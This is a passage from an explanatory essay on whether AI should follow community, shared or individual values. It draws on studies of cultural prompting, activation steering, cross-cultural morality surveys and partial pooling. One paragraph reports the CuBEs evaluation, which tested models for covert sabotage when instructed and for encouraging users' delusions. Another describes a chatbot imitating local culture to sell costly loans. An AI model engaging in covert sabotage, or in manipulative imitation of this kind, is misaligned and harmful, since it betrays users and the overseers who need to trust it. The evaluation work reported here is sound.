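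Each aim needs its own test. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, stress that a model can react to a label without representing the people it describes. In their example, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer the same option. A model that swapped the groups would still match the overall figure of 50 percent. If these were the shopkeeper's two towns, the model would give the wrong advice in both while appearing accurate overall. Wu and Bodhwani also classified 29 studies by aim and by whose views they measured, and found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views in a particular country.

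### Where models fall on a map of values

Tao and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence for cultural prompting. They used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which come from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions cover topics such as religion, trust in other people, abortion and respect for authority. A statistical procedure combines a country's answers into two scores, which are its coordinates on the map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

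The researchers put the ten questions in English to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024. They told each model to answer first as an average human being, then as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They varied the wording, averaged the results and placed the models on the map with the same procedure as the countries. They used the straight-line distance between a model and a country to measure how far apart their values were.

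When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to the named country's for 71 percent of countries. That share was 78 percent for GPT-4 and 81 percent for GPT-4 Turbo.

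The results varied widely around these averages. With GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming Finland made the model's answers less Finnish. Part of the average improvement might have required little knowledge of any country. The models started on one side of the map, so moving towards the middle would have brought their answers closer to most countries. That can't easily explain the result for Jordan, which is far from the middle.

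The survey is also very different from the shopkeeper's problem. None of its ten questions is about how much of a windfall someone should share, and Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations.

Researchers have since tested cultural prompting on newer models. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) report that it brought seven of eight models, including GPT-5, closer overall to six countries, although answers for France got worse. Eren and colleagues found that it reduced the average distance for all five open models they tested.

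### Shifting a model's values from the inside

Steering a model's activations is meant to be a more precise way to give it a culture's values, because researchers can try to move one value and leave the others alone. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tested this on small versions of three families of open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as the target cultures.

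The researchers replaced survey questions with 600 dilemmas, because models often answer direct questions about values neutrally or refuse to answer. In one dilemma, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They used half of the dilemmas to build steering vectors and the other half for testing. They also checked the dilemmas with 65 people in Vietnam. For six of the ten values, people's survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the matching dilemmas.

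Naming the country produced a significant improvement in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country. A longer prompt, which described a typical citizen's values using survey averages, did so in five. Combining this description with a steering vector did so in 11. These are the distances to each country before and after the combined treatment:

| Model | Denmark | India | Mexico | Vietnam |
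|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.08 to 0.48 | 3.59 to 0.63 | 3.81 to 0.59 | 2.97 to 0.30 |
| Gemma | 2.14 to 1.63 | 3.66 to 0.75 | 3.90 to 1.60 | 3.05 to 1.67 |
| Llama | 1.71 to 1.30 | 2.45 to 1.86 | 2.65 to 2.05 | 1.80 to 1.14 |

Steering brought Qwen close to all four countries but barely moved Llama, so a community's results would depend heavily on which model it used. Steering also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. In the version that hurt performance most, Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 61 to 53 percent, while Qwen and Llama lost three points or less.

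The written descriptions also had problems. The prompt describes the typical Dane as "not very happy", although Denmark regularly comes near the top of international happiness rankings. A model that follows a stated profile will also reproduce the profile's mistakes.

Steering was also less precise than the researchers had hoped. When they moved a model along one axis of the map, it moved along the other as well. They measured this with a ratio:

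entanglement = shift on the other axis / shift on the intended axis

A ratio of 0 would mean that only the intended value changed. With steering vectors alone, the ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81, so each point of intended change came with roughly three quarters of a point of unintended change. Adding the description of a typical citizen lowered the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but made little difference for the other two models.

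Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also related among humans. Countries with more secular values tend to have stronger self-expression values, with a correlation of 0.474, so some joint movement in a model is realistic. But at this correlation, one axis accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other, so many countries depart from the pattern. Steering would be least reliable for communities that depart from it, such as one that is both deeply religious and unusually tolerant.

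The researchers also needed survey data to set the steering strength. For each country, they chose the strength that brought the model closest to that country's position on the map. Nobody has surveyed most villages and minorities, so they have no position on the map. Someone would first have to ask their members what they value or watch what they do.

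## The case for shared values and fixed limits

An AI can learn a community's values from behaviour, or a general model can be told which community it serves. Either way, the system then acts on its picture of what that community values. Supporters of the third position would instead start from widely shared values and let an AI follow local custom only within fixed limits.

People in both towns probably agree that it is good to help a friend and that the shopkeeper's money belongs to her. An assistant could assume this in either town and rely on local custom only for how much she should give. It would refuse to help the neighbours lie to her about how much the friend needed, even if they thought the lie was acceptable.

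The position makes a factual claim, that communities share important values, and a moral claim, that some limits should hold whatever a community thinks. Someone could accept the first and still deny that outsiders may set limits for a community.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists' records provide some of the best evidence for shared values. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together. For example, two people who want the same field can fight over it, which harms both, or they can divide it, leave it to whoever had it first, or let the stronger one have it. The researchers used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.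 They predicted that people in every society would consider all seven good.

To test this, they used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They studied 60 societies from six regions of the world. At least one trained ethnographer had stayed in each society for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, and settled these cases by discussion, but they never disagreed about whether a judgement was favourable.

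They ended up with 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable:

| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Unfavourable judgements | Societies with a favourable judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
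| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

No society in the sample condemned any of the seven behaviours, but this doesn't show that every society praises them all. The average society had favourable judgements on 4.4 of the seven, and only nine societies had one on dividing disputed resources. Curry and colleagues think many of these gaps exist because ethnographers didn't write everything down. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive did tend to show more of the seven values (a correlation of 0.43).

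The study also provides little evidence about generosity, which matters most for the shopkeeper. The readers found plenty of praise for sharing and criticism of stinginess, but they left general sharing out of the count because they often couldn't tell whether the recipients were relatives, friends or strangers.

### Agreement on what is good, but not on what comes first

Two communities can share all seven values and still give opposite advice when the values conflict. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present in a society, not how strongly people held it or which value took priority in a conflict. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others did the reverse. In some, the duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming, while in others keeping the group together mattered more.

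In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of disagreement within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Wong doubts that any framework can show that one answer is uniquely correct in every serious conflict of this kind.

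People can also agree on a value while meaning different things by it. In another comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, and the other thought an equal split was fairer.

Property is a more serious case. Nearly every society in the sample valued respect for property, but Curry and colleagues report that who could own what varied considerably, and that property could include other people. In a society with slavery, someone who returned a runaway to his owner would be respecting property. An AI that started from this shared value would need something else to rule out treating people as property.

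### Self-driving cars and runaway trolleys

Surveys of moral dilemmas show a similar mixture of agreement and difference. Visitors to the Moral Machine website decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. The groups differ in features such as size, age, sex and species. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reported on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

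The researchers also grouped countries by how similar their answers were and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many East Asian and Muslim-majority countries. In the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, people had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

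Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used another part of the site, where 70,000 people answered three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts:

- In Switch, a man can redirect the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker.
- In Loop, he can also redirect it, but it will spare the five only because the one worker's body stops it.
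- In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of the trolley, which will kill him and save the five.

On average across countries, 81 percent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers take this as a sign that the order comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

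However, levels of acceptance differed by country. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan were. Average approval of pushing the man in Footbridge was 51 percent, so the majority would approve in some countries and disapprove in others. An AI trained only on the universal ordering could rank pushing as harder to justify than pulling a switch, but it couldn't predict whether people in a given country would find either acceptable.

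The country differences may also have a social cause. Acceptance of sacrifice was lower in countries where people have fewer chances to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more to lose by voicing an opinion that makes them seem untrustworthy. If so, countries could differ partly in what people feel able to say, although the researchers note that social pressure could also change what people think.

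Both studies recorded what volunteers said they would do in invented situations. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. The findings therefore can't show what most people in a country think or how they would behave. Still, the ordering held in every country, which is notable because the same type of volunteer gave quite different levels of approval in different places.

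### A town that lends unequally

Even a perfect record of what a community does wouldn't settle what an AI should do there. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own research on values in language models. Following the philosopher David Hume, they separate what is from what ought to be, and say that evidence about people's moral beliefs does not by itself justify claims about what should be done.

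Suppose an AI learns from a town of 1,000 adults, of whom 100 belong to a minority. When someone from the majority asks for a loan, lenders agree 60 times in 100. When someone from the minority asks, with the same income and the same record of repayment, they agree 20 times in 100. Under maximum-entropy IRL, the method in the onion soup experiment, the extra reward for lending over refusing is the logarithm of the odds:

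majority borrower: ln(60/40) = 0.41

minority borrower: ln(20/80) = −1.39

The AI would infer that lending to someone from the minority is worth 1.8 points less, and would advise lenders accordingly. The inference would accurately describe the lenders' behaviour. Leaving group membership out of the features might not help, because the AI could learn much the same thing from the borrower's surname or street.

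The record also consists mostly of the majority's decisions. If the minority has less money to lend, its members might make only 40 of 2,000 recorded decisions, or 2 percent, despite being 10 percent of the adults. Even if they lent to everyone equally, their decisions would hardly change what the AI learned. Some minority members would stop asking for loans after a few refusals, and the AI might conclude that they didn't need any. The average would also hide the views of majority members who object to the custom. The AI would mostly learn the habits of the people with money to lend and treat them as the town's values.

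Smith and Kurzban give a reason to expect this outside lending too. They argue that people often support norms that benefit them, sometimes at a cost to others. Where some people have more power to set norms, a community's behaviour may largely reflect those people's interests.

Starting from shared values doesn't solve the problem by itself. Curry and colleagues found nobody who condemned deferring to superiors, one of the seven behaviours they studied, and an AI that gave deference great weight might tell the minority to accept the lenders' decisions. Agreement among 60 societies shows what people believe, as the lending record shows what people do, but neither establishes what is right. A limit on what an AI may learn from the town therefore also needs a moral argument.

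### Filters, consensus and human rights

Children pick up racial biases by observing adults. To stop an AI from doing the same, Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding filters to local learning, one to monitor what goes into the AI while it learns and another to monitor what it does. In the town, the first could remove discriminatory loan decisions, and the second could block advice to refuse someone because of their background.

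The filters would enforce the law or the governing principles of the society where the AI operates. They would block discrimination in lending if the country bans it and the town ignores the ban, but they would allow it if the law itself excludes the minority. To refuse in that case, the AI would need a standard from outside the society.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers can base a shared standard for AI on principles that people with different moral beliefs would accept on reflection, without having to discover the one true morality. One of his proposals is an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on the same principles for different reasons. One person might oppose torture because God forbids it and another because it violates a person's autonomy, but they could still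 agree on a rule for AI. Gabriel considers human rights a possible basis for a worldwide consensus.

An overlapping consensus requires more than similar behaviour. The town's lending custom would not qualify, however common it is, because the minority has good reason to reject it. But the lenders might also reject a rule of equal treatment, and then there would be no consensus unless someone judged their objection unreasonable. That is a moral judgement, and people from other traditions might dispute it.

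A human-rights floor is a more definite version of the idea. Developers would take a list of rights, such as the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and forbid an AI to help violate them anywhere. The Declaration prohibits discrimination, so an AI could not advise the lenders to treat borrowers differently because of their background. The floor would leave much else to local custom. For instance, no human right determines what share of a windfall the shopkeeper owes her friend, so an assistant would still have to learn that from her community or from her.

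Documents that many countries negotiate may also be easier for a model to represent faithfully. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The summaries often changed the values in the originals. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. The model better preserved the values in texts from the United Nations and UNESCO. The researchers suggest that language written to achieve consensus protects against such changes, though these texts may simply have been closer to what the model had learned from its mostly English data. The study is exploratory and the model is long obsolete.

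The main objection to using human rights as a minimum standard is that they are the product of a culture. Johnson and colleagues note that critics accuse the Universal Declaration of privileging Western liberal values, and warn that making one ethical tradition universal can push others aside. In 1947, before the Declaration was adopted, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association argued that what one society considers a human right, another may consider antisocial.

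The ethnographic evidence gives this objection some support. Curry and colleagues found people around the world praising several behaviours that concern duties to others, such as loyalty to family and deference to superiors. Wong asks whether their list has room for autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life, which is central to many lists of rights. The seven shared values could not justify a floor that gave autonomy great weight.

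But it matters who is objecting. The lenders may call equal treatment a foreign idea while the minority borrowers, who belong to the town as much as the lenders do, are asking for it. An AI that dropped the rule out of respect for local culture would then be taking the lenders' side in a local dispute. The objection is stronger against a long, detailed list of rights than against a few protections for those with the least power, because a long list would decide many questions on which people within a community reasonably differ.

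### When an AI imitates someone's culture

Some harms don't involve a harmful norm. A moneylender could give a chatbot the local dialect, proverbs and forms of politeness so that borrowers trust it as they would a neighbour, then use it to sell them an expensive loan. A filter for discrimination wouldn't flag the chatbot, because these manners are all acceptable in the town.

Oliveira and colleagues see a danger in AI that mimics a person's culture to win trust. They call for safeguards against abuse and research on when imitation helps people and when it harms them, but they don't propose a ban. The same danger applies to general models, since a moneylender could ask one to write like a local. A familiar way of speaking can make good advice easier to follow, so a sensible limit would target deception, for example by forbidding an AI to claim that it grew up in the borrower's town. The limit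 would have to apply everywhere, because local custom can't protect borrowers who don't know that an outsider is imitating it.

### What developers' rules say about local norms

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that let their models adapt within fixed limits. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can change many of a model's defaults, such as its tone, but they can't override the highest-ranked rules. A company could therefore tell a model about the gift-giving customs in the shopkeeper's town, and the model could take them into account unless they conflicted with a higher rule.

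The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement. In it, Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It also asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could accept, which is close to an overlapping consensus. The prohibitions mostly concern catastrophes, so they would not cover the town's lenders. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, but this protection depends on the law, as Oliveira and colleagues' filters do.

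A written limit also has to hold in conversations with people from different places. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models for six unwanted behaviours, including political bias, stereotyping, carrying out covert sabotage when instructed and encouraging a user's delusions. One language model played a user in simulated conversations, each set either in one of 12 countries or in no particular country. Another model scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

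The country often made a substantial difference. Some models looked much worse when the scenario named no country, and others looked better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, averaging 8.8 on political bias with no country and 2.7 across the 12 countries. Some of the difference may come from the topics, because scenarios without a country tended to raise American political disputes, while those set in a particular country raised issues such as religion and colonialism. But Anthropic's models scored close to the minimum for sabotage and for encouraging delusions in every setting, so at least some limits can hold across cultural contexts.

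People also disagreed about what counts as a violation. The researchers asked 60 people, five from each country, to judge short examples of the behaviours. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of 11 questions. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about some uses of stereotypes than majorities elsewhere. Developers who want a universal rule against stereotyping would still have to decide whose threshold to use.

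These results are preliminary. Every conversation was in English, and each average for a given model, behaviour and country came from about nine conversations. Each country had only five participants, so choosing different people could easily have changed a majority. Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that countries are only rough stand-ins for cultures.

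## The case for modelling individuals instead of cultures

A person's culture may be only a rough guide to their values, just as a country may be only a rough guide to a culture. Supporters of the fourth position therefore want an AI to learn each user's values from that user. They argue that people within a culture differ from one another more than cultures differ on average. If they are right, a separate model for each culture would replace one misleading average with several and encourage the AI to treat everyone as a typical member of a group.

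The shopkeeper may be one of those who would rather invest the money, even in the town where most people would give it away. After keeping her accounts for a year, an assistant might have evidence that she has lent money to this friend twice and regretted it both times. Her town's average generosity would add little to that evidence.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

To compare the two kinds of difference, statisticians divide the total variation in a population into two parts:

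total variance = variance of the country averages + average variance within countries

The between-country share is the first part divided by the total. It would be 100 percent if everyone in each country were alike, and 0 if all countries had the same average.

For generosity, the best worldwide figures come from a survey of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured altruism partly with a question close to the shopkeeper's problem: if you unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, how much would you donate? They combined the answer with people's ratings of their own willingness to give to good causes. They had chosen these questions because the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real money. They measured five other traits in a similar way:

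| Trait | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% |

Nearly 88 percent of the variation in altruism was therefore between people in the same country. Suppose someone picked two countries at random and then one person from each. If altruism follows a bell curve in every country, the person from the more altruistic country would be more altruistic only about 61 percent of the time.

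These shares are too low because a short survey measures people imprecisely. Someone who names 100 euros on Monday might name 200 on Friday, and this noise counts as variation within the country. When people answer single questions of this kind twice, the correlation between their answers is typically 0.5 to 0.6. Dividing the between-country share for altruism by those correlations would raise it to between 21 and 25 percent. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share doesn't exceed 50 percent for any of the traits, which would leave at least half the variation among people in the same country.

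A person's region, usually a state or province, predicts altruism somewhat better than their country does. Country, age, sex and self-rated ability in maths together accounted for 13 percent of the variation in altruism. When the researchers replaced country with region, this rose to 19 percent. Some of the increase would have happened by chance, because there are many more regions than countries. The rest suggests that country averages hide local differences that a community's own AI might learn. But even people of the same age and sex in the same region differed a great deal.

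Research on broader values supports the same conclusion. In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared three sets of surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence.

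This result supports the fourth position less than it may seem to. Countries can resemble one another because each contains the same mix of very different people, or because most people everywhere agree. Fischer and Schwartz also found wide agreement among individuals on autonomy, relationships and competence. An AI might need neither a cultural model nor an individual one for those values, and supporters of shared values could cite the finding as evidence for their own view.

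The balance may also change over time. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, formal education and technologies such as the internet have made countries more alike and the people within them more varied. She thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably have got a different result a few decades earlier. If she is right, the case for individual models is stronger now than it used to be, but it could be weaker in places with little schooling or internet access.

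### How much ethnicity explained in the onion soup game

The same calculation shows how little an AI would learn about a particular player in the onion soup game from being told that player's ethnic group. Oliveira and colleagues report F = 11.81 for the difference in sharing between 110 Latino and 190 White participants. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With two groups and 300 people, the share of the variation that the group label explains is:

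share explained = F / (F + 300 − 2) = 11.81 / 309.81 = 0.038

This is about 4 percent. The formula applies to a one-way analysis, which compares the groups without adjusting for anything else. The paper doesn't specify the kind of analysis, but a one-way analysis of the published averages and standard deviations gives an F of about 12.3, close enough to the reported F that rounding could explain the difference.

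Four percent makes almost no difference to a guess about one player. Predicting the overall average for everyone would give a typical error of about 0.242 onions per soup, and predicting each person's group average would reduce it to 0.237. With 300 people, even a difference this small can be statistically significant.

Each player had only 60 seconds to share, so much of the remaining 96 percent may be luck and hesitation rather than stable differences in character. The label might therefore explain more of a player's usual generosity than of their behaviour in a single minute. But gender had twice the effect of ethnicity in this experiment, and few people would want an assistant to become less generous when it learned that its user was a woman. The average difference between ethnic groups is no better a reason to change how an assistant treats someone.

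### Patterns that hold for groups but not for people

Group averages can also mislead an AI about which characteristics go together. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern found among groups also holds among the people in them. These invented figures for two towns show how it can happen:

| | Lower earners | Higher earners | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | earn 100, give 12% | earn 200, give 8% | earn 150, give 10% |
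| Second town | earn 300, give 22% | earn 400, give 18% | earn 350, give 20% |

The richer town gives away a larger share of its income, but within each town, wealthier people usually give less. An AI that saw only the averages might conclude that richer people are more generous, and advise the shopkeeper's wealthier neighbour to give more than she does, on the mistaken grounds that people like him usually do.

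In cross-cultural psychology, Geert Hofstede described national cultures on four dimensions that companies and researchers still use widely. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different* that he found these dimensions by comparing countries and did not find matching ones among individuals. Schwartz uses one set of values to describe people and another to describe countries. A country's score on a scale such as individualism therefore summarises how that country differs from others, and an AI can't assume that the same scale describes how two citizens of that country differ.

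The distinction also matters for the steering experiments by Dang and colleagues, who defended some unintended changes in their models by citing the correlation between secular and self-expression values. That correlation is between countries, so it doesn't show whether secular people in Mexico are more tolerant than their religious neighbours. It therefore can't justify a model built on the assumption that they are.

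Critics of national averages have made related complaints for decades. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* reviews several, including the neglect of variation within countries and the difficulty of reducing a culture to a few numbers. These complaints are relevant to cultural prompting, since naming a country in a prompt is much like requesting a national average.

### When the same answer means different things

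Comparisons between countries also depend on people using rating scales in the same way, which they often don't. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, a habit known as acquiescence. Others prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. If these habits are more common in one country than another, the countries' scores will differ even where their values don't.

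Suppose two people rate how important helping friends, success and tradition are to them, from 1 to 6. One answers 5, 4 and 5, and the other answers 6, 5 and 6. Both rank the three identically, though the second person's higher ratings make them seem to care more about friends. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their answers, which gives the two people the same scores. But this would also erase a real difference if the second person did care more about everything.

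To re-examine a claim that Schwartz's theory fits less developed societies somewhat less well, Strack and Dobewall used a more elaborate method on European Social Survey data from 33 countries. They statistically separated acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey questions, from two dimensions of values: growth against protection, and social against personal concerns. How well a theory of values seems to fit different societies can depend partly on how strong this tendency is.

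People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. A woman who gives away a fifth of her income might call herself generous if her neighbours give a tenth, and stingy if they give half. This reference-group effect would make countries look more alike than they are, so it could overstate the evidence for individual models. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether this effect or differences in response style could explain their results, and ruled out both.

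Questions with concrete amounts reduce the problem. The 1,000-euro question makes up almost two thirds of Falk and colleagues' altruism score, and an amount of money leaves less room for interpretation than a rating of one's own generosity. Their trust measure lacks this advantage because it relies on a single self-rating. Oliveira and colleagues' method has an advantage over surveys because it learns from behaviour and so avoids rating scales altogether.

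### Models that stereotype other people's morals

A model that falls back on a group average may have the wrong average. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, compared models' guesses about people's moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. An earlier study by Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, asked GPT for its own answers rather than its guesses about other people's.

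*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would respond to statements about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They repeated each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. Then they measured the distance between the models' estimates and the survey results across all six concerns.

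The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. People make a similar mistake when they think their own group is more virtuous than outsiders.

The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and questioned the models in the participants' languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The same pattern appeared in data from 63 countries on the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues studied, so it doesn't depend on one theory of morality.

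The main survey took place online, so its participants may have been more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. The OpenAI models that Dolan names, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all came out in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

The study found errors about averages, but the objection to cultural models would hold even if the averages were perfectly accurate, because the average for Nigeria would still be wrong about most Nigerians. An assistant that tries to learn about one Nigerian user may still start with the same bias if it is built on a general model, because its first guesses about her will come from that model.

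### Learning one person's values

To learn about individuals, an AI needs data that record who said what. Ordinary preference tuning usually discards this information. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to preserve it. 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to the rater's profile, so researchers can check whether people with the same background want the same things. The newer Community Alignment dataset is larger.

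Predicting a person's values from a few of their opinions has proved difficult. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict others. The leading models at the time were only 55 to 65 percent accurate. They also found that demographic information alone could not describe a person's values precisely, which supports the fourth position's complaint about group labels.

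A person's behaviour in one situation can also be a weak guide to their behaviour in another. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, tested whether people who are generous in one economic game are generous in others. Their largest sample came from a panel of Norwegians recruited from the national population register. People who gave more in the dictator game also tended to contribute more in the public goods game, but the correlation was only 0.22. One choice therefore explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the other, even though both were about sharing money with strangers.

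Observing more choices made later behaviour easier to predict. Reigstad and colleagues sorted the Norwegians by what they had done in both games and looked at their behaviour about four months later. Those who had given nothing in either game cooperated about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for those who had given part of their money and about 60 percent for those who had given everything. Results from the United States were similar. People seem to have lasting tendencies to cooperate, but an AI would have to see several decisions to estimate them.

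### Starting with the group and moving towards the person

An AI doesn't have to choose between a person's group and their own record. Partial pooling uses both, giving the record more weight as it grows:

estimate = w × person's own average + (1 − w) × group average

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of the person's decisions that the AI has seen. The constant k is the variance of one person's decisions around their usual level, divided by the variance of people's usual levels around the group average. The more erratically each person acts, and the less people differ from one another, the larger k is and the more decisions the AI needs to see before it relies mainly on the person's record.

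Suppose the assistant wants to estimate how much of any extra money the shopkeeper gives away. All the numbers here are invented. A person's decisions vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and people's usual levels vary around the town average with a standard deviation of 10. Then k is 400 divided by 100, or 4. The shopkeeper's own decisions average 10 percent. The table gives the assistant's estimates if her town's average is 30 percent and if it is 60 percent:

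| Decisions seen | Weight on her record | Estimate in a 30% town | Estimate in a 60% town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 14% | 20% |
| 36 | 0.9 | 12% | 15% |

At first the estimate depends entirely on the town, but after 36 decisions the town makes a difference of only three points. The group average is therefore most useful for newcomers, and a wrong average causes the largest errors early on. If the assistant had mistaken the 30 percent town for the 60 percent town, because of a stereotype or a badly chosen label, its estimate would still be 15 points too high after four decisions.

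How long the town's average remains useful depends on the kind of decision. The assistant could see her extend credit to customers every day, but she may come into a large sum of money only once or twice in her life. It could use her decisions about credit to predict what she would do with the money, but the Norwegian results suggest that even similar choices can be weakly related. For rare and important decisions, the town's average might remain the best starting point for years.

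Partial pooling can also work on several levels. An estimate for a village with few recorded decisions can start at the average for its region, and an estimate for a villager can start at the average for the village. Oliveira and colleagues could have tried something similar with the soup game. They had almost ten traces per player on average, which was enough to begin adjusting a group's reward function to individuals, although so little data would not reveal much about any one player.

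### What a person's own record leaves out

A small difference between averages can have large effects on how people live. Suppose 55 of every 100 adults in one town think people should pay a fine for keeping a whole windfall, and 45 of every 100 do in another. If the towns are the same size, knowing which town someone lives in explains only 1 percent of the variation in opinion. But if each town decides by majority vote, the first will impose the fine and the second won't. An assistant that dismissed the 1 percent as trivial would give bad advice about the fine.

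Real averages may matter in a similar way. In the data from Falk and colleagues, only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience was between countries, yet a country's average patience helps to predict its level of economic development. This doesn't show that patience makes countries rich, since wealth could also make people patient. Differences between country averages were also rarely just noise. For altruism, 80 percent of pairs of countries differed significantly, even by a strict standard.

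Norms are even harder to fit into a model of one person, because they depend on what other people expect. Two shopkeepers with identical values and identical records could live in towns where the neighbours expect opposite things. An assistant could not tell from their records which of them will lose customers if she keeps the money. Fischer and Schwartz's exception was conformity values, the ones most closely connected with meeting other people's expectations. They found that only these looked like good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

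The assistant could ask the shopkeeper what her neighbours expect, and often she would know. But the landlords who misjudged other landlords' views on unmarried couples also lived among the people they were describing. If she misjudges her neighbours too, an assistant that learns only from her will repeat her mistake, and it would have to learn from the neighbours to correct it.

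## How much societies differ in sharing, fairness and cooperation

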